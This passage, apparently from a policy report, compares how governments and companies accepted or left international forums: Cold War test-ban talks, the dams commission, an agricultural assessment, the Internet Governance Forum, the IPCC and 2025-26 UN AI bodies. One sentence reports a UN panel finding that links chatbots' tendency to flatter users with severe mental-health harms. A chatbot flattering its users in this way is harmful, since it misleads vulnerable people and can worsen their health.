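The formulas give the same result at about 45 kilotons, so the argument was about small tests. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton test. The Americans now put this number at 25,000, and the Soviets eventually reduced theirs to 3,000. Because each unexplained earthquake might lead to a demand for an inspection, the choice of formula was politically important.

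The Americans also presented a new theory that a country could hide a test by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, because the cavity might weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. Albert Latter, a physicist who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported one, defended the theory at the meeting. On Kydd's account of credible messengers, Bethe should have been persuasive, because he was admitting something that hurt his own cause. But he was on the American team, and at the 1958 conference he had presented a paper arguing that this kind of concealment was impossible. The Soviets dismissed the theory as speculation, and Fedorov asked whether Latter had come to help or prevent an end to testing.

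The scientists had room to disagree about the new American data. Fisk told American officials that the new results were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*. An American panel admitted, in the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, that they were still a small sample. Both judgments are fair, so the Americans did not necessarily produce the data to escape from an agreement. But a party that has made concessions for an agreement will naturally be suspicious when its rival brings new evidence that would require more of them.

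The two meetings were similar enough in composition to suggest that equal numbers and scientific expertise alone did not produce the 1958 agreement. The main difference was what depended on the scientists' conclusions. In 1958 nobody had settled what status the experts' report would have. By late 1959 the report was the technical foundation for a treaty, and senior American officials had written their scientists' terms of reference. Fedorov treated the report almost as a contract. A forum can be called technical at both stages, but its members have much less freedom to change their minds once a treaty depends on their earlier findings.

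### One neutral official or three partisan ones

The diplomats also had to decide who would run the inspections, and at first they made good progress. The Soviet Union wanted the two blocs to have equal numbers on the commission that would oversee the system, and in 1961 both sides accepted 11 members: four from the West, four from the East and three from uncommitted countries. If a decision needed six votes, either bloc could win by persuading two of the three uncommitted members.

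By 1960 the three nuclear powers had also agreed on a single administrator, who would need the consent of all three and would probably come from an uncommitted country. He would have five deputies, two from each side and one from an uncommitted country. For inspections, the West had moved away from using neutral inspectors. In May 1960 it suggested that Western nationals inspect the Soviet Union and Soviet nationals inspect the United States and Britain. The Soviet Union preferred teams drawn equally from both sides.

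On 21 March 1961 Tsarapkin, now the chief Soviet negotiator, withdrew support for the single administrator. He proposed a council of three instead, with one member each from the Soviet bloc, the Western bloc and the neutral countries, who would have to "act in agreement". People called this the troika, after a Russian sled pulled by three horses.

Khrushchev had first demanded a three-headed leadership for the UN itself at the General Assembly in September 1960. He was angry with the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, over the UN's operation in the Congo, which Moscow thought had worked against its interests. The Soviet Union also still resented that the UN had extended Trygve Lie's term as Secretary-General in the early 1950s despite strong Soviet objections. Histories of the period often credit Khrushchev with saying that there are neutral countries but no neutral men, which is an argument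 against any single chair.

He had a point, since an administrator has to make judgments and the choice of nationality can't guarantee what those will be. But the proposed remedy would have let the Soviet member stop an inspection of the Soviet Union. Western negotiators replied that the control body could then not act effectively, and they worried about setting a precedent for the UN. TIME's *Russia* argued more bluntly that a unanimity rule would guarantee the Russians a veto at every step. Baruch had tried to remove the veto over punishment, but this rule would have created one within the inspectorate, where it could stop anyone from finding a violation.

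On 30 August 1961 the West offered a compromise that would let any seven of the commission's 11 members dismiss the administrator. The West and the Soviet bloc each had four seats and neutral countries had three, so the Soviet bloc could have removed him with the support of all three neutral members. This would have provided a way to remove a hostile administrator without paralysing a fair one. Moscow never seriously considered the offer, because that evening it announced it would resume nuclear testing.

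The timing of the troika proposal makes it look like a pretext. Jacobson and Stein conclude that preparations for the new tests must have been under way by 21 March, when Tsarapkin proposed the troika. In April John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, thought that the Soviets wanted to avoid a prompt agreement, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. In June Khrushchev suggested that he might drop the troika if the two sides negotiated a test ban together with general disarmament, which would be an odd concession if he believed that no administrator could be neutral.

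Some evidence points the other way. The American delegation complained on 21 April that the Soviets had not moved "in even the most minute particular", but two weeks earlier Tsarapkin had accepted the West's numbers for the commission. Moscow had also tried to restrict the administrator's powers since the start of the talks. Moscow probably did distrust a single neutral official, and probably found this distrust more useful once it wanted to resume nuclear testing.

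Equal numbers on the commission and a veto over the administrator's appointment would have given the Soviet Union a lot of protection if it had wanted an agreement. Tellingly, Moscow accepted equal numbers, which anyone can count, less than three weeks after rejecting a single neutral administrator.

### Three powers in Moscow

The treaty that followed had no inspectorate, so the parties did not have to agree on an administrator. Representatives of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union initialled it in Moscow on 25 July 1963, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground.

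The three governments negotiated the treaty directly. Each could use its own instruments to detect most of the tests the treaty banned, so they no longer needed a third party to do the monitoring. Barth argues that they settled for a limited treaty, which left out underground tests, because the forum had not produced agreement on detecting small ones.

The earlier forums' clearest contribution was to identify which part of the problem was difficult. Richards and Zavales write in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the most important technical issues in monitoring a complete ban became apparent between 1958 and 1963. Without the experts' conference, governments might have taken longer to see that a ban on atmospheric tests needed much less inspection than a ban on underground ones.

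A forum with neutral members also helped make a partial ban respectable. In March 1962 the test-ban talks moved to an Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee that included eight countries from outside the two blocs. On 25 July the Brazilian delegate suggested concentrating on tests in the atmosphere and outer space, and within weeks all eight supported a partial ban. On 27 August the United States and Britain proposed a draft that covered the same three environments as the eventual treaty and required no international controls.

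Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already offered Moscow an uninspected ban on atmospheric tests in September 1961, and officials in Washington had been considering a partial treaty before Brazil suggested one. Jacobson and Stein think the eight neutral countries' support influenced when the Americans presented the draft. That influence was modest, but a convening body can have it without any power to decide. Brazil could also suggest a partial ban without either superpower having to admit that it was giving up on a complete one.

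Meanwhile, the United States was learning that it could detect more without Soviet help than it had assumed. In March 1962, American and British experts estimated that Western stations outside the Soviet Union could already detect about 125 shallow seismic events in the country each year, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962). The international network would have detected about 1,000 a year, but not until about 1965. Better national instruments reduced what a neutral inspectorate could add, although they could not settle the argument about small underground tests.

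The treaty also had causes that had little to do with forums. The National Security Archive stresses growing public concern about radioactive fallout, which made a ban on atmospheric tests popular even without a ban on underground ones. The years of meetings probably made the treaty easier to draft, but it might have been reached without them. Its effect was also limited, since testing moved underground and the superpowers went on developing new weapons.

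The three-power format also had the drawback of leaving out important states. France had sent scientists to the 1958 conference, but its premier, Charles de Gaulle, told Khrushchev on the second day that France would not accept a test ban without wider disarmament. China was not there. The American experts had orders to insist on a system that would cover Chinese territory, but their government did not recognise the Communist authorities in Beijing, so they had to call the system "worldwide" and avoid naming China. A small group can agree more easily partly because it excludes the states most likely to refuse.

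### Russia and a Swiss host

In 2026 Russia objected to the host country. On 14 September Alexander Grushko, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out Switzerland as a venue for talks on the war in Ukraine. According to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, he complained that little was left of Swiss neutrality and that Switzerland had in effect become an associate member of NATO. The next day the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, also cited Switzerland's decision to join sanctions against Russia, according to TASS's *Switzerland not being considered for new round of Ukraine talks*. She added that Russia's leadership would make the final decision on a venue.

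Russia had been making this complaint for four years. Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Switzerland adopted almost all of the European Union's sanctions. Ignazio Cassis, then the Swiss president and now its foreign minister, argued that this was compatible with neutrality. According to Kommersant, another Russian newspaper, Russia put Switzerland on its list of unfriendly states and said it would not consider mediation by countries that had joined the sanctions. Cassis's argument depends on neutrality meaning, roughly, staying out of wars and alliances. Moscow also expects a neutral host to stay out of economic pressure. Switzerland can therefore be neutral in Cassis's sense but not in Moscow's, and both are familiar ideas of neutrality.

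Russia did not always act on the complaint. Its delegation met the Americans and Ukrainians in Geneva on 17 and 18 February 2026, seven months before Grushko ruled the city out. Russia also accepts the United States, NATO's most powerful member, as the mediator. If closeness to NATO were disqualifying, Russia should object more to the United States as mediator than to Switzerland as host.

One explanation is that the United States can offer something Switzerland cannot. Zartman and Touval would expect a party to accept a biased mediator that has influence over its enemy. A host contributes much less, and other countries can usually provide the same service, so Russia could punish Switzerland for the sanctions without losing much. Russia had already named Abu Dhabi as an acceptable alternative.

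Others still accepted Switzerland. On 8 September President Zelensky named it as a possible venue, along with the United Arab Emirates and Turkey, according to Vesti, a Russian state news outlet. Switzerland responded to Moscow by continuing to offer. After the three delegations met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, Fakti.bg reported that Cassis preferred Geneva for another round and that a ministry spokesman had promised support for any diplomatic effort towards a just and lasting peace. Cassis thought that the United States should remain the main mediator.

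Russia's refusal changed the venue but did not stop the talks. An objection to the venue is much easier to resolve than the Soviet objections of 1946 and 1961, which were about who would control the decisions. The refusal also shows that a host can lose one party's confidence through its policies elsewhere, even when the forum stays the same. Switzerland had offered only a place to meet, but Moscow turned it down because of Swiss sanctions.

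## Companies and states in technology assessments: dams, crops and the internet

Diplomatic talks like those over Ukraine seldom include companies. From the late 1990s, however, several international bodies brought companies, campaigners and governments together to assess disputed technologies. The World Commission on Dams, which worked from 1998 to 2000, went furthest in giving seats to the opposing sides.

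### Choosing the dams commission

By the mid-1990s, protests were delaying large dams in many countries, and campaigners directed much of their anger at the World Bank, which had paid for hundreds of them. In 1996 the Bank's own evaluators reviewed 50 of these dams and concluded that most were worth having. But under the Bank's newer social and environmental policies, 13 were unacceptable, 24 were only "potentially acceptable", and 13 clearly passed. Campaigners obtained a leaked copy of the review and demanded an independent one.

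In April 1997 the World Bank and IUCN, a conservation organisation, invited 39 people from all sides of the dispute over large dams to a workshop in Gland, Switzerland. For *A Watershed in Global Governance?*, Dubash, Dupar and colleagues (2001) followed the World Commission on Dams while it worked and interviewed many of those involved. A Bank official told them that the Bank had needed a partner whom the dams' opponents trusted. The Bank's importance as a lender helped to bring in the companies, so the two hosts together could attract both sides, which neither could have done alone.

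The workshop agreed on an independent commission whose main tasks would be to review how well large dams had served development and to develop "internationally acceptable standards" for planning, building and running them. The guidelines that later caused so much trouble were therefore part of the original mandate, which the Bank and the industry representatives at Gland had accepted.

Choosing the members was harder. A working group of World Bank and IUCN staff picked Kader Asmal, South Africa's water minister, as chair. His approval of a large dam reassured companies, and his campaigning against apartheid reassured activists. But campaigners called the group's first list of commissioners "an insult" because it had no direct representatives of affected communities and no active opponents of dams. The campaigners threatened to leave, the working group threatened to go ahead without them,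 and Asmal threatened to resign. In January 1998, about three months late, an enlarged group with people from the different sides agreed on 12 names.

The most important addition was Medha Patkar, who led a movement against dams on India's Narmada River. She sat on the commission with Göran Lindahl, chief executive of the engineering company Asea Brown Boveri (ABB), and Shen Guoyi of China's water ministry. A former president of the International Commission on Large Dams (ICOLD), the dam builders' professional association, soon joined them. All the commissioners served in a personal capacity. A forum of 68 members advised them, and 53 public, private and civil-society organisations pledged money, according to the World Commission on Dams' *Dams and Development* (2000).

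The sides disagreed about which commissioners were for or against dams, although the membership looks balanced. Brazil's movement of dam-affected people thought most of the commissioners were pro-dam and stayed mainly because of Patkar. India's water officials thought both Indian members were against dams. In *Overreach and Response*, Briscoe (2010), the Bank's senior water adviser at the time, recalls that he considered the commission "heavily stacked with anti-dam activists". Parity is therefore harder to verify than it seems, because people must first agree on which side each member belongs to.

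Governments had less influence than companies or campaigners. Only one ministry official, from China, attended the Gland workshop, though some state utilities and river authorities also sent people. One influential activist told Dubash and colleagues that the anti-dam movement would take part only if governments' involvement was weak. At this stage, the organisers put the campaigners' acceptance first. The working group never considered giving the World Bank a seat, because the main campaign groups would have left.

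### What the guidelines required

The commission published its report in November 2000. It concluded that dams had contributed a great deal to human development, but that people and the environment had too often paid "an unacceptable and often unnecessary price". All the remaining commissioners signed it, and Patkar added a comment criticising the wider model of development behind dams.

The recommendations had three levels. Few people objected to the five core values, such as equity and efficiency, or to the seven strategic priorities, such as considering alternatives before choosing a dam. The 26 guidelines were more specific. Planners would identify and negotiate with everyone whose rights a project might affect or who would bear its risks. Projects would need the free, prior and informed consent of indigenous and tribal peoples. Operators would face an evaluation of each dam's performance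 every five years.

Briscoe lists two more demands on lenders. Development banks would finance no new dams until the outstanding problems of earlier ones were resolved, and no water projects in countries that were not negotiating in good faith with their neighbours over shared rivers. His summary is hostile, as he led the Bank's review of the report and argued against adopting the guidelines.

Asmal described the commission as "strictly advisory" in his preface and later said the guidelines were not laws, but Briscoe counts more than 60 uses of the word "compliance" in the chapter that sets them out. On 16 November 2000, two campaign groups and 109 other signatories called on public lenders to adopt the recommendations immediately and to stop funding new dams until they could show they had complied with this and other demands.

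The World Commission on Dams could not force anyone to follow its guidelines, but the World Bank could have made them a condition of its loans, and a poor country that needed the money would have had little choice. This is a serious problem for the idea of a purely advisory body. When governments judge a forum's mandate, they therefore have to consider who else might enforce its advice.

### Whether the guidelines lost the governments and the industry

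Many of the responses support the view that the guidelines went too far. Brazil praised the core values but warned that if the Bank treated the guidelines as requirements, it would be unable to finance new dams. India called the recommendations and guidelines unacceptable. Nepal wrote that nobody could implement them. China objected that negotiated outcomes conflicted with its way of making decisions, which it considered more democratic. Even Norway, which liked the report and was not asking the Bank for loans, thought its parliament should have the final say when the parties disagreed.

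In 2003 the World Bank accepted the values and priorities but said it would not comply with the guidelines. It argued that prior informed consent gave some groups a veto over the state, and that several rounds of negotiation would make it almost impossible to build any dam. It also preferred to work with countries that were not yet talking to their neighbours about shared rivers. Campaigners accused Briscoe of pressing developing countries to reject the report, an accusation he calls "risible". Dubash and colleagues suggest instead that the Bank had often imposed conditions on borrowers before, but this time found their objections a convenient reason to change little.

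The dam industry was divided. ICOLD feared that the recommendations would create so much uncertainty that investors would abandon new projects. Companies had hoped for clear rules that would let them build without protests, but many thought they had been given an open-ended duty to negotiate. However, the Swedish builder Skanska promised to try to follow the recommendations, and the developers of two dams, in Laos and Uganda, checked their projects against them and publicised the mostly favourable results. Large energy companies could switch to other kinds of power station, so they had less to lose from the report than specialist dam builders did.

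The guidelines cannot be why China left, however, because Shen formally resigned in early 2000, before the commission began preparing its final report. The Chinese government later claimed to have withdrawn in 1998, which may be when it lost interest. About a year into the work, it had refused to allow a full study of one of its dams. It also withheld basic technical data on its 22,000 large dams, almost half the world's total. Dubash and colleagues report that officials had come to suspect the commission of opposing dams, at a time when China was building the enormous Three Gorges Dam.

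India's objections also began before the guidelines. Its water officials wanted a bigger role in choosing the commissioners, and they later complained that the commission had ignored their data on successful dams. The industry associations also criticised the evidence, arguing that the commission should have compared each dam with what would have happened without it. These complaints were about the commission's membership and findings, so they would have remained even if it had published its review without the guidelines.

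Parties also withheld information from the review. The commission collected data on 125 dams but got permission to publish the individual figures for only 50. A staff member said governments and utilities feared opponents would use the data against them. In Thailand, the World Bank and the state electricity company rejected a study of the Pak Mun Dam because they thought it used the wrong economic model, but they never shared their own models. The Bank helped create the commission and sent its president to the launch, but it held back some information and refused to use the most demanding part of the commission's output.

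The guidelines probably ruined the commission's best chance of having its work used, but several parties had turned against it earlier. A more diplomatic drafting process might have helped. The commissioners did not show a draft to the advisory forum, and Briscoe claims this broke an agreement. The commission's staff replied that they had promised to produce interim conclusions, not to circulate them. Industry members told the assessors that a review would have improved the report. But Dubash and colleagues doubt the commission would have finished if it had opened the final text to everyone.

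The commissioners had also drifted away from the people they were supposed to speak for. ABB gave up most of its hydropower business during the process, and when other industry members complained, Lindahl offered to resign, but his colleagues did not want to replace him so late. Jan Veltrop, the former ICOLD president, seems never to have had the full trust of ICOLD's members. So people from the dam industry could sign the report without the industry supporting it. Two years of shared visits and discussion had helped the commissioners agree with each other, but their colleagues at home had not taken part.

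*Reflections on the WCD as a Mechanism of Global Governance* (Dubash, 2010) argues that such commissions are better at spreading norms than at making rules. The record mostly fits this. The African and Asian development banks planned to use parts of the report, and the US Export-Import Bank drew on it for draft guidelines. But Briscoe maintains that no dam-building country accepted the 26 guidelines. Both main accounts come from people with a stake in the subject. The World Resources Institute, for example, helped to run the 2001 assessment and had a representative on the commission's forum. But the two accounts agree that governments accepted the principles much more readily than the detailed instructions.

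### Seed companies and the agricultural assessment

The next large experiment, the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development (IAASTD), asked companies to accept findings but gave lenders no guidelines to enforce. It was supposed to establish how research could reduce hunger and poverty. The World Bank and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) began planning it in 2002, and other international agencies joined them. More than 400 scientists contributed. Its director, Robert Watson, had previously chaired the UN's climate panel.

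Its governing bureau had about 60 members, half representing governments and the rest from campaign groups, companies, farmers' and consumers' organisations and research institutions. Companies could help to oversee the assessment, but only governments could approve the final summary. This difference mattered when the drafts were unfavourable to makers of genetically modified (GM) crops.

Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF resigned from the IAASTD after a draft highlighted the risks of GM crops and warned that the crops could cause problems for developing countries (Adam 2008, in the Guardian). Monsanto and Syngenta left in October 2007, according to *How the science media failed the IAASTD*, an article by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops. The resignations became widely known only in January 2008, three months before governments met to approve the report.

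The two companies gave no public explanation, but their trade association, CropLife International, complained on their behalf that the drafts lacked the industry's perspective and that its arguments for GM crops were making no progress. CropLife then refused to endorse the published report. AgriBusiness Global's *CropLife International Responds To Report* says it refused because it believed the assessment had failed to recognise how biotechnology and crop protection could improve harvests, though it still supported the project's original goals.

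Nature's editorial *Deserting the hungry?* (2008) argued that the companies were wrong to withdraw. Supporters of the assessment replied more sharply that the companies were rejecting the advice of lead scientists they had helped select, as Global Agriculture's *Monsanto, Syngenta withdraw from IAASTD* puts it. Deborah Keith, a Syngenta employee, had been one of the original authors of the biotechnology synthesis, according to GMWatch's *The row over the IAASTD report*, a piece by one of her co-authors.

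This is a good answer to any claim that the industry had no voice. It does not settle whether the scientists treated biotechnology fairly, because a company can help choose an author and still find that the author is mistaken. But it suggests that parties accept a panel's composition only provisionally, since these companies approved of the selection before anyone knew what the scientists would conclude and left once they had seen a draft.

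The attendance rule from the theory section treats attending as a single decision. But when a party can resign at any time, joining is much less risky. It can try to influence the text and, if that fails, leave before its name appears on the report. Early participation is therefore weak evidence that a company will accept the findings. Organisers could make leaving more embarrassing, for example by publishing each member's written reasons for resigning, but some companies might then never join.

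The assessment probably lost little data through the resignations, since it relied mainly on FAO, governments, public research centres and published studies. But Monsanto and Syngenta were each spending around $800 million a year on agricultural research, while the 15 public centres of the CGIAR network together spent less than $500 million, according to IPBES's *International Assessment of Agricultural Science and Technology for Development*. The resignations would have done far more damage if the assessment could not have drawn on public research.

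Governments met in Johannesburg in April 2008, and the published IAASTD report lists 58 that approved its executive summary. Australia, Canada and the United States did not fully approve it and recorded their reservations in an annex, but all three welcomed the assessment as a "valuable and important contribution". Global Agriculture's *About the IAASTD Report* attributes their reservations mainly to the passages on genetic engineering, industrial farming and trade. It acknowledges that the late withdrawals made it harder to win acceptance for the report in some circles, but says they did not reduce its quality.

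IAASTD therefore weakens the idea that the dams commission would have kept all the parties if it had only reviewed the evidence. The agricultural report offered policymakers options and imposed nothing, but the evidence itself may threaten a company whose product is under review, because a finding that GM crops were risky or unnecessary could still influence regulators and customers.

### A forum with no oversight of the internet

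The Internet Governance Forum avoids this problem because it makes no findings that could bind or condemn anyone. It grew out of a dispute over who should control the internet's system of names and addresses. ICANN, a non-profit company in California, managed the system under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, and the US government had to approve any change to the central list of top-level domains. At a UN summit in Geneva in December 2003, several governments, including China and Brazil, wanted a more international arrangement. The participants could not agree and asked the UN Secretary-General to set up a working group.

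The working group had 40 members from governments, companies and civil society. In mid-2005 it recommended a new forum where all three groups could discuss internet policy as equals. It could not agree on oversight, so it offered governments four models. One would have created a Global Internet Council, made up of governments and linked to the UN, to take over oversight from the United States. Another would have created no new oversight body.

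The United States had already announced on 30 June 2005, shortly before the working group's report came out, that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the central list. In September the European Union proposed giving governments collectively more say, which isolated the Americans. Condoleezza Rice, the US Secretary of State, then wrote to the British foreign secretary, whose country held the EU presidency, and urged the Europeans to reconsider.

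Governments settled the matter in November, just before a second summit opened in Tunis. ICANN and the American contract stayed in place. In return, critics of the arrangement got a vaguely defined promise of "enhanced cooperation" between governments, and a forum. The Tunis Agenda, the summit's final text, describes the forum as a neutral, non-binding process that has "no oversight function", does not replace any existing organisation and has no part in the technical running of the internet.

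The working group had helped by keeping the forum separate from the question of oversight. If it had recommended a single body for both, the United States would probably have rejected the whole proposal. Instead, the Americans could accept the forum because the same text protected what they wanted to keep. They were also in a strong bargaining position, because the existing system would continue if the summit failed.

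The forum first met in Athens in 2006 and has met every year since. It has no fixed membership, so companies, officials, engineers and campaigners can attend. The Tunis Agenda allows it to make recommendations "where appropriate", but in practice its organisers have mostly produced summaries and voluntary advice. This restraint has probably mattered as much as the mandate, because repeated formal recommendations could have restarted the argument about oversight even if the founding text stayed the same.

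Critics call the forum a talking shop, and in 2012 a UN working group asked for more tangible results. It has helped people from different sectors get to know each other and exchange ideas, but it is hard to name a major policy that would not exist without it. In 2016 the United States gave up its contract with ICANN and handed its role to ICANN's own community of companies, governments, engineers and users, refusing to transfer it to any intergovernmental body. Years of discussion at the forum may have made that easier to accept, but American officials had planned such a transfer since the 1990s, and the 2013 Snowden disclosures about US surveillance had increased the pressure for it.

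Governments have renewed the forum each time its mandate came up, for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015. In December 2025, after a review of the 20 years since Tunis, the UN General Assembly made it a permanent UN forum but gave it no power over the internet or companies. A body with weak output can thus last a long time, though perhaps mainly because nobody has much reason to close it.

### Governments that edit the findings

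The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces findings, and some of its 195 member governments depend heavily on oil and gas. Most of them have stayed since 1988, partly because they help to word the summaries. Scientists write the long reports, which governments can accept only as a whole. Governments then go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line and decide on the wording by consensus. The authors attend and can reject wording that contradicts the underlying chapters.

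At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement that people were affecting the climate. After a long argument over which adjective to use, delegates agreed that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence. The statement was cautious, but because oil exporters had approved it along with everyone else, they could no longer easily dismiss it as the opinion of a few scientists.

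This procedure reduces the harm an adverse finding does to a government. A government that cannot remove an unwelcome fact may still soften the sentence or add a qualification. It also learns, before the text is public, what it will have to defend at home. Most parties to the dams commission had no such opportunity, and the companies in the agricultural assessment had no vote on the final summary.

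Critics argue that the procedure makes the summary weaker and less informative. In Berlin in 2014, delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, because the grouping might have affected their negotiations over who should reduce emissions most. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped to lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut about three-quarters of his section of the summary. The deleted material remained in the full report, which fewer politicians read. The authors still had to agree to what was left, so the procedure did not make the summary false.

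Approving a finding does not oblige a government to act on it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the same report. They had accepted the summary's wording but did not want it to become the agreed basis for stricter targets.

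| Body | Membership | Output | Who left or held back | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Commission on Dams | 12 commissioners from opposing sides, serving personally | A review of evidence and 26 guidelines | China's commissioner resigned; India rejected the report; the World Bank refused to apply the guidelines | Some lenders and companies used parts of it |
| IAASTD | A bureau split between governments and other groups, with more than 400 scientists contributing | An assessment with policy options | Monsanto, Syngenta and BASF resigned; Australia, Canada and the United States withheld full approval | 58 governments approved the summary, but there was no follow-up assessment |
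| Internet Governance Forum | Open to governments, companies, engineers and campaigners | Discussions, summaries and voluntary advice | No major party left for good | Regular contact, but few policies that clearly depend on it |
| IPCC | 195 governments, with scientists as authors | Reports with summaries that governments approve line by line | The United States announced its withdrawal in 2026 | A shared factual basis for climate negotiations |

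Control over the text seems to explain more of these departures than membership does. In the agricultural assessment, the US government and Monsanto faced broadly the same criticism of GM crops. The government could argue about the summary in Johannesburg and then record its reservations, but Monsanto had no vote there. An AI company would be in Monsanto's position in any assessment that only governments approve. The comparison is imperfect, because a government has many interests besides seeds and usually finds it harder than a company does to walk out of an international meeting.

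Giving companies a vote on findings about their own products would probably drive the campaigners away, as giving the World Bank a seat on the dams commission would have done. Letting companies publish a dissent with the report would be less likely to do so. Patkar thought the dams report did not go nearly far enough, but she was able to explain why in its pages, and she signed it.

Influence over the wording has limits too. American officials had helped edit the IPCC's summaries for more than three decades, but in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from it and dozens of other international bodies. Influence over the summaries was of little value to an administration that rejected the aims of climate policy altogether.

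## How governments have responded to AI forums

In February 2026, a month after ordering the United States out of the IPCC, the Trump administration voted against appointing the members of a UN scientific panel on AI. In July it sent an official to the meeting where governments discussed that panel's first report. A government's statements about a forum can be a poor guide to its actions, so it helps to record the two separately, using the five steps of acceptance: consent, attendance, level of delegate, information and use of the output.

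### Two votes, six months apart

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025, in resolution 79/325. The panel reviews existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and publishes a report every year. The Dialogue convenes governments, companies and others to discuss international cooperation and share what they have learned, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The panel is closer to an inquiry because it publishes findings, but nobody has asked it to investigate a particular state or company.

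The resolution passed by consensus, which the United States could have prevented by asking for a vote. At the same meeting, it asked for a vote on a routine text about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text, which passed 114 to 1 with 19 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. American diplomats may have disliked the AI resolution, but they were willing to stand alone against a text, so their consent was more deliberate than it might seem from the words "without a vote".

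On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Another 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote at all. Absences are common in the Assembly and may mean nothing, but only about 60% of the membership voted in favour.

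The American representative objected to the panel's mandate. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so her objection makes more sense as a prediction that the mandate would grow, as the OPCW's did in 2018. It could also have been an objection in principle to any UN role in AI, in which case a weaker mandate would not have helped.

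She also objected to the panel "as currently constituted". The phrase may refer to the panel's membership, although the United Nations' account of the meeting records no American criticism of any particular member.

Earlier in the same meeting, the Assembly appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, and nobody asked for a vote. The Unit has a much stronger mandate than the AI panel because it can inspect and investigate, but the bodies it investigates are the UN's own agencies. The United States was therefore comfortable with a UN body that investigates, as long as it investigated the UN itself.

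It is less clear why the United States, under the same president, allowed the panel in August but opposed the appointment of its members in February. Perhaps the panel seemed easier to ignore before it had members. Or perhaps the February vote was an easy way to protest, because the appointments were going to pass anyway.

Ukraine, by contrast, supported the panel and joined a statement by the European Union and others welcoming it, but abstained because of the expert whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine said this person manages a leading Russian state bank and called that a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names as a single list, so Ukraine could not reject one expert without rejecting the other 39. Voting on a list makes objections to a panel's members look milder than they are, because a state that dislikes one member will usually vote for the list anyway or,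 at most, abstain.

Other governments supported the panel but tried to influence how it would work. China asked it to make capacity-building (help for countries that lack AI expertise and equipment) a core issue. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and deal with disagreements, and to publish these procedures. Either request could reduce the risk of an unwelcome finding. China's would shift the panel's attention to a subject on which Chinese developers have little to fear, and Britain's would make it harder to slip a biased finding into a report.

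### A panel that stopped short of advice

The panel presented its first report to the Dialogue in July. According to Tanner and colleagues, it found that the length of software tasks AI systems can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods for controlling these systems lag behind. It also documented links between severe mental health harms and chatbots' tendency to flatter their users. Chatbot companies might not welcome this finding, but a finding about chatbots in general is easier for a company to accept than one about its own product.

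The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, recommended no policies because they feared politicising the evidence. It is unclear how far this was their own decision. The Assembly had told the panel to be "non-prescriptive", which rules out telling governments what to do but might not rule out listing options, as the agricultural assessment of 2008 did. Bengio and Ressa therefore seem to have chosen to interpret the instruction strictly.

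The World Commission on Dams suggests that AI forums were wise to avoid recommendations, since governments welcomed the commission's general principles but rejected its detailed guidelines. However, a government can praise a report that recommends nothing, and then do nothing, without contradicting itself. The American presence in Geneva and China's warm words about the UN therefore do not by themselves show that either government will act.

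Avoiding recommendations also does nothing to prove that the panel is independent. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised the report on this point a week after it appeared, in *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. A report probably can't establish independence by itself, because nobody can tell from the finished text who argued for leaving a paragraph out, or whether a member with ties to a government or company was involved. The published procedures that Britain asked for would be more useful, particularly if they showed how the members had settled their disagreements. They would not satisfy Ukraine, which objected to a person's job rather than to how he or she would draft.

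The panel will soon find it harder to maintain its restraint. Between annual reports it is writing shorter briefs, including one on how well different instruments of AI governance work. The United States prefers voluntary arrangements with developers, while the EU's AI Act imposes binding duties. A brief comparing the two approaches could make one of them look bad, even if the panel recommended neither.

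A second difficulty is the panel's association with the UN Secretary-General's campaign for a new framework. The panel held its second meeting alongside the Bridgetown summit in November (WAM, *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety*, 2026). The day before the summit, it released a brief on capacity-building that highlighted the value of countries testing AI systems in their own languages. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then cited the brief at the summit, where he was asking governments for the framework. This was not improper, and the brief's point about languages is hardly controversial. But a government that already suspects the UN of wanting to regulate AI would have trouble separating the scientists from the campaign.

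### Working-level in Geneva

Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the American delegate at the July Dialogue. She spoke about adopting AI, economic growth and protecting liberty. Tanner and colleagues describe this as working-level participation, a diplomatic term meaning that no minister or other senior political figure came.

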